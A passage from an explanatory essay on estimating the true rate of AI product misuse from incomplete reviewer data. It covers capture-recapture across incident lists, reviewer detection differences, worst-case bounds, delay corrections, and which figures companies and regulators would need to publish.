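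According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), the estimate is not biased in this way if one list picks up every event with the same probability. In the example, if the second list were a random 15% of all events, it would share only 30 with the first, and the formula would give the correct total of 1,000.

Researchers can also use more lists and model which events get reported. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines four sources on deaths at sea and lets the chance that a source reports an incident depend on how many people died. A similar model for AI could account for the greater coverage of severe incidents. But researchers would still have to make assumptions about events that appear on none of the lists, however many they use.

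Missing some of the matches between events can make the estimate too high instead. If researchers recognised only 30 of the 60 shared events, the estimate would double to 1,000. This could easily happen with AI incidents because the databases define and group them differently, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers miss harm even in the flags they read, and comparing reviewers with each other can show how much. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a method for this, and Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, applied it to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. It uses one equation for how much tax people evade and another for the fraction that the examiner detects, which varies between examiners. In its simplest form,

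cases found = true cases × the examiner's detected fraction.

Suppose a company gives two reviewers 1,000 random flags each. One confirms 200 as harmful and the other confirms 120, and all of these confirmations are correct. If the first reviewer catches everything, the 2,000 flags contain about 400 harmful ones, compared with the 320 confirmed. If the first catches only 80%, there are about 500. The company can tell from the two counts that the second reviewer finds 60% as much as the first, but to estimate the total it also has to assume or measure how much the first misses.

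Feinstein's estimates of unpaid tax were very close to the earlier official ones. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out evasion that no examiner could find. Likewise, agreement between estimates of AI misuse wouldn't rule out a new kind of misuse that no reviewer recognised.

A company could also use this method to study overload by including each day's staffing in the second equation. If reviewers miss more on days when colleagues are ill, the company can estimate how much a heavy workload lowers the detected fraction. Staff illness is useful because it probably doesn't affect misuse. School holidays would be a poor choice because they could change the numbers of both reviewers and abusers.

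### Worst-case bounds

Without a random sample, a company or an outsider can still calculate the lowest and highest possible number of harmful flags. If reviewers read *K* of *F* flags and confirm *D*, the number lies between

*D* and *D* + (*F* − *K*).

If reviewers read 4,000 of 16,000 flags and find 800 harmful, the total number of harmful flags is between 800 and 12,800, because the 12,000 unread flags could all be harmless or all be harmful. This range assumes only that reviewers correctly judge the flags they read.

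The range is usually too wide to show a trend. In the example, before use quadrupled, reviewers read every flag and confirmed 0.8 harmful ones per 10,000 conversations. Afterwards, the true number could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 per 10,000, so misuse may have become rarer or more common. The published fall to 0.2 is the most favourable possible interpretation.

The range narrows under the plausible assumption that unread flags are harmful no more often than those reviewers read. At most 20% of the 12,000 unread flags would then be harmful, and the upper limit would fall from 12,800 to 3,200. The assumption is reasonable if reviewers start with the flags most likely to be harmful. It fails if they start with the most alarming flags and those are false more often than the rest.

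The economist Charles Manski is known for work on bounds like these, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using his methods with AI incident databases. But a database doesn't record how many incidents never reached it, so its cases could provide only a lower limit.

### Adjusting for delay

If reviewers eventually read every flag, a company can correct its recent figures by dividing the number of cases confirmed so far by the share of cases it has usually confirmed after the same amount of time.

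| Flags that arrived | Confirmed so far | Share normally confirmed by now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 190 | 95% | 200 |
| Two weeks ago | 160 | 80% | 200 |
| Last week | 100 | 50% | 200 |

The confirmed cases seem to have almost halved in two weeks, but misuse has been steady. Nicholson and colleagues mention a similar but shorter delay, in which complete COVID-19 test results usually took four to five days to arrive.

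The correction fails when the delay is growing, as it does during an overload. Suppose reviewers usually get through 50% of cases in the first week but now get through only 25%. The 100 confirmed cases then represent 400, but the company would still estimate 200. A company can avoid this error by tracking what share of each week's flags reviewers have read and scaling up by that share, but the resulting estimate is fair only if they read flags in order of arrival or at random. Flags that expire unread need a separate estimate.

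### What companies and regulators would have to publish

For outsiders to make these corrections, a company would have to publish at least the following figures for each quarter.

| Figure | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of conversations or users | Calculate rates |
| Flags received, read by people, closed by software and expired unread, by month of arrival | Recognise overload, calculate bounds and adjust for delay |
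| Size and hits of a random sample of flags | Estimate the harm among all flags |
| Size and hits of a random sample of all use, with the error rates of whoever labelled it | Estimate the true harm rate |
| Dates and effects of changes to classifiers, thresholds, triage rules and policies | See which periods are comparable |

Brunner and Chia similarly ask health authorities to publish negative tests as well as positive ones. Negative results matter for misuse too, because 800 confirmed cases are 80% of 1,000 reviews but only 0.8% of 100,000.

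The two random samples together would also give an estimate of recall. If the estimates are 3,200 harmful flags from the sample of flags and 4,000 harm events from the sample of all use, recall is about 80%. The second sample costs far more. A company that could afford only the first could still publish a fair estimate of flagged harm, as long as it didn't present this as an estimate of all harm.

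A regulator that collects incident reports would need to publish how many it received, how many its staff reviewed and how long the reviews took. It should also have staff investigate a random sample of the reports they would otherwise leave unread. Neither step would show how many incidents companies failed to report. The regulator could investigate that only by inspecting the companies' own records.

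Companies may worry that publishing such figures would help abusers. Exact thresholds probably would, but quarterly totals published a few months late would help them little. Bad publicity may be a bigger obstacle, since a company that measures misuse properly will often report more of it than a competitor that doesn't look for it. A legal requirement that applied to all companies would remove that disadvantage.

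Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, but for every daily sample it stores the selected posts, their sampling weights and labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model that produced those labels. An independent auditor with access to records like these could check a company's estimate without making any user's conversations public.
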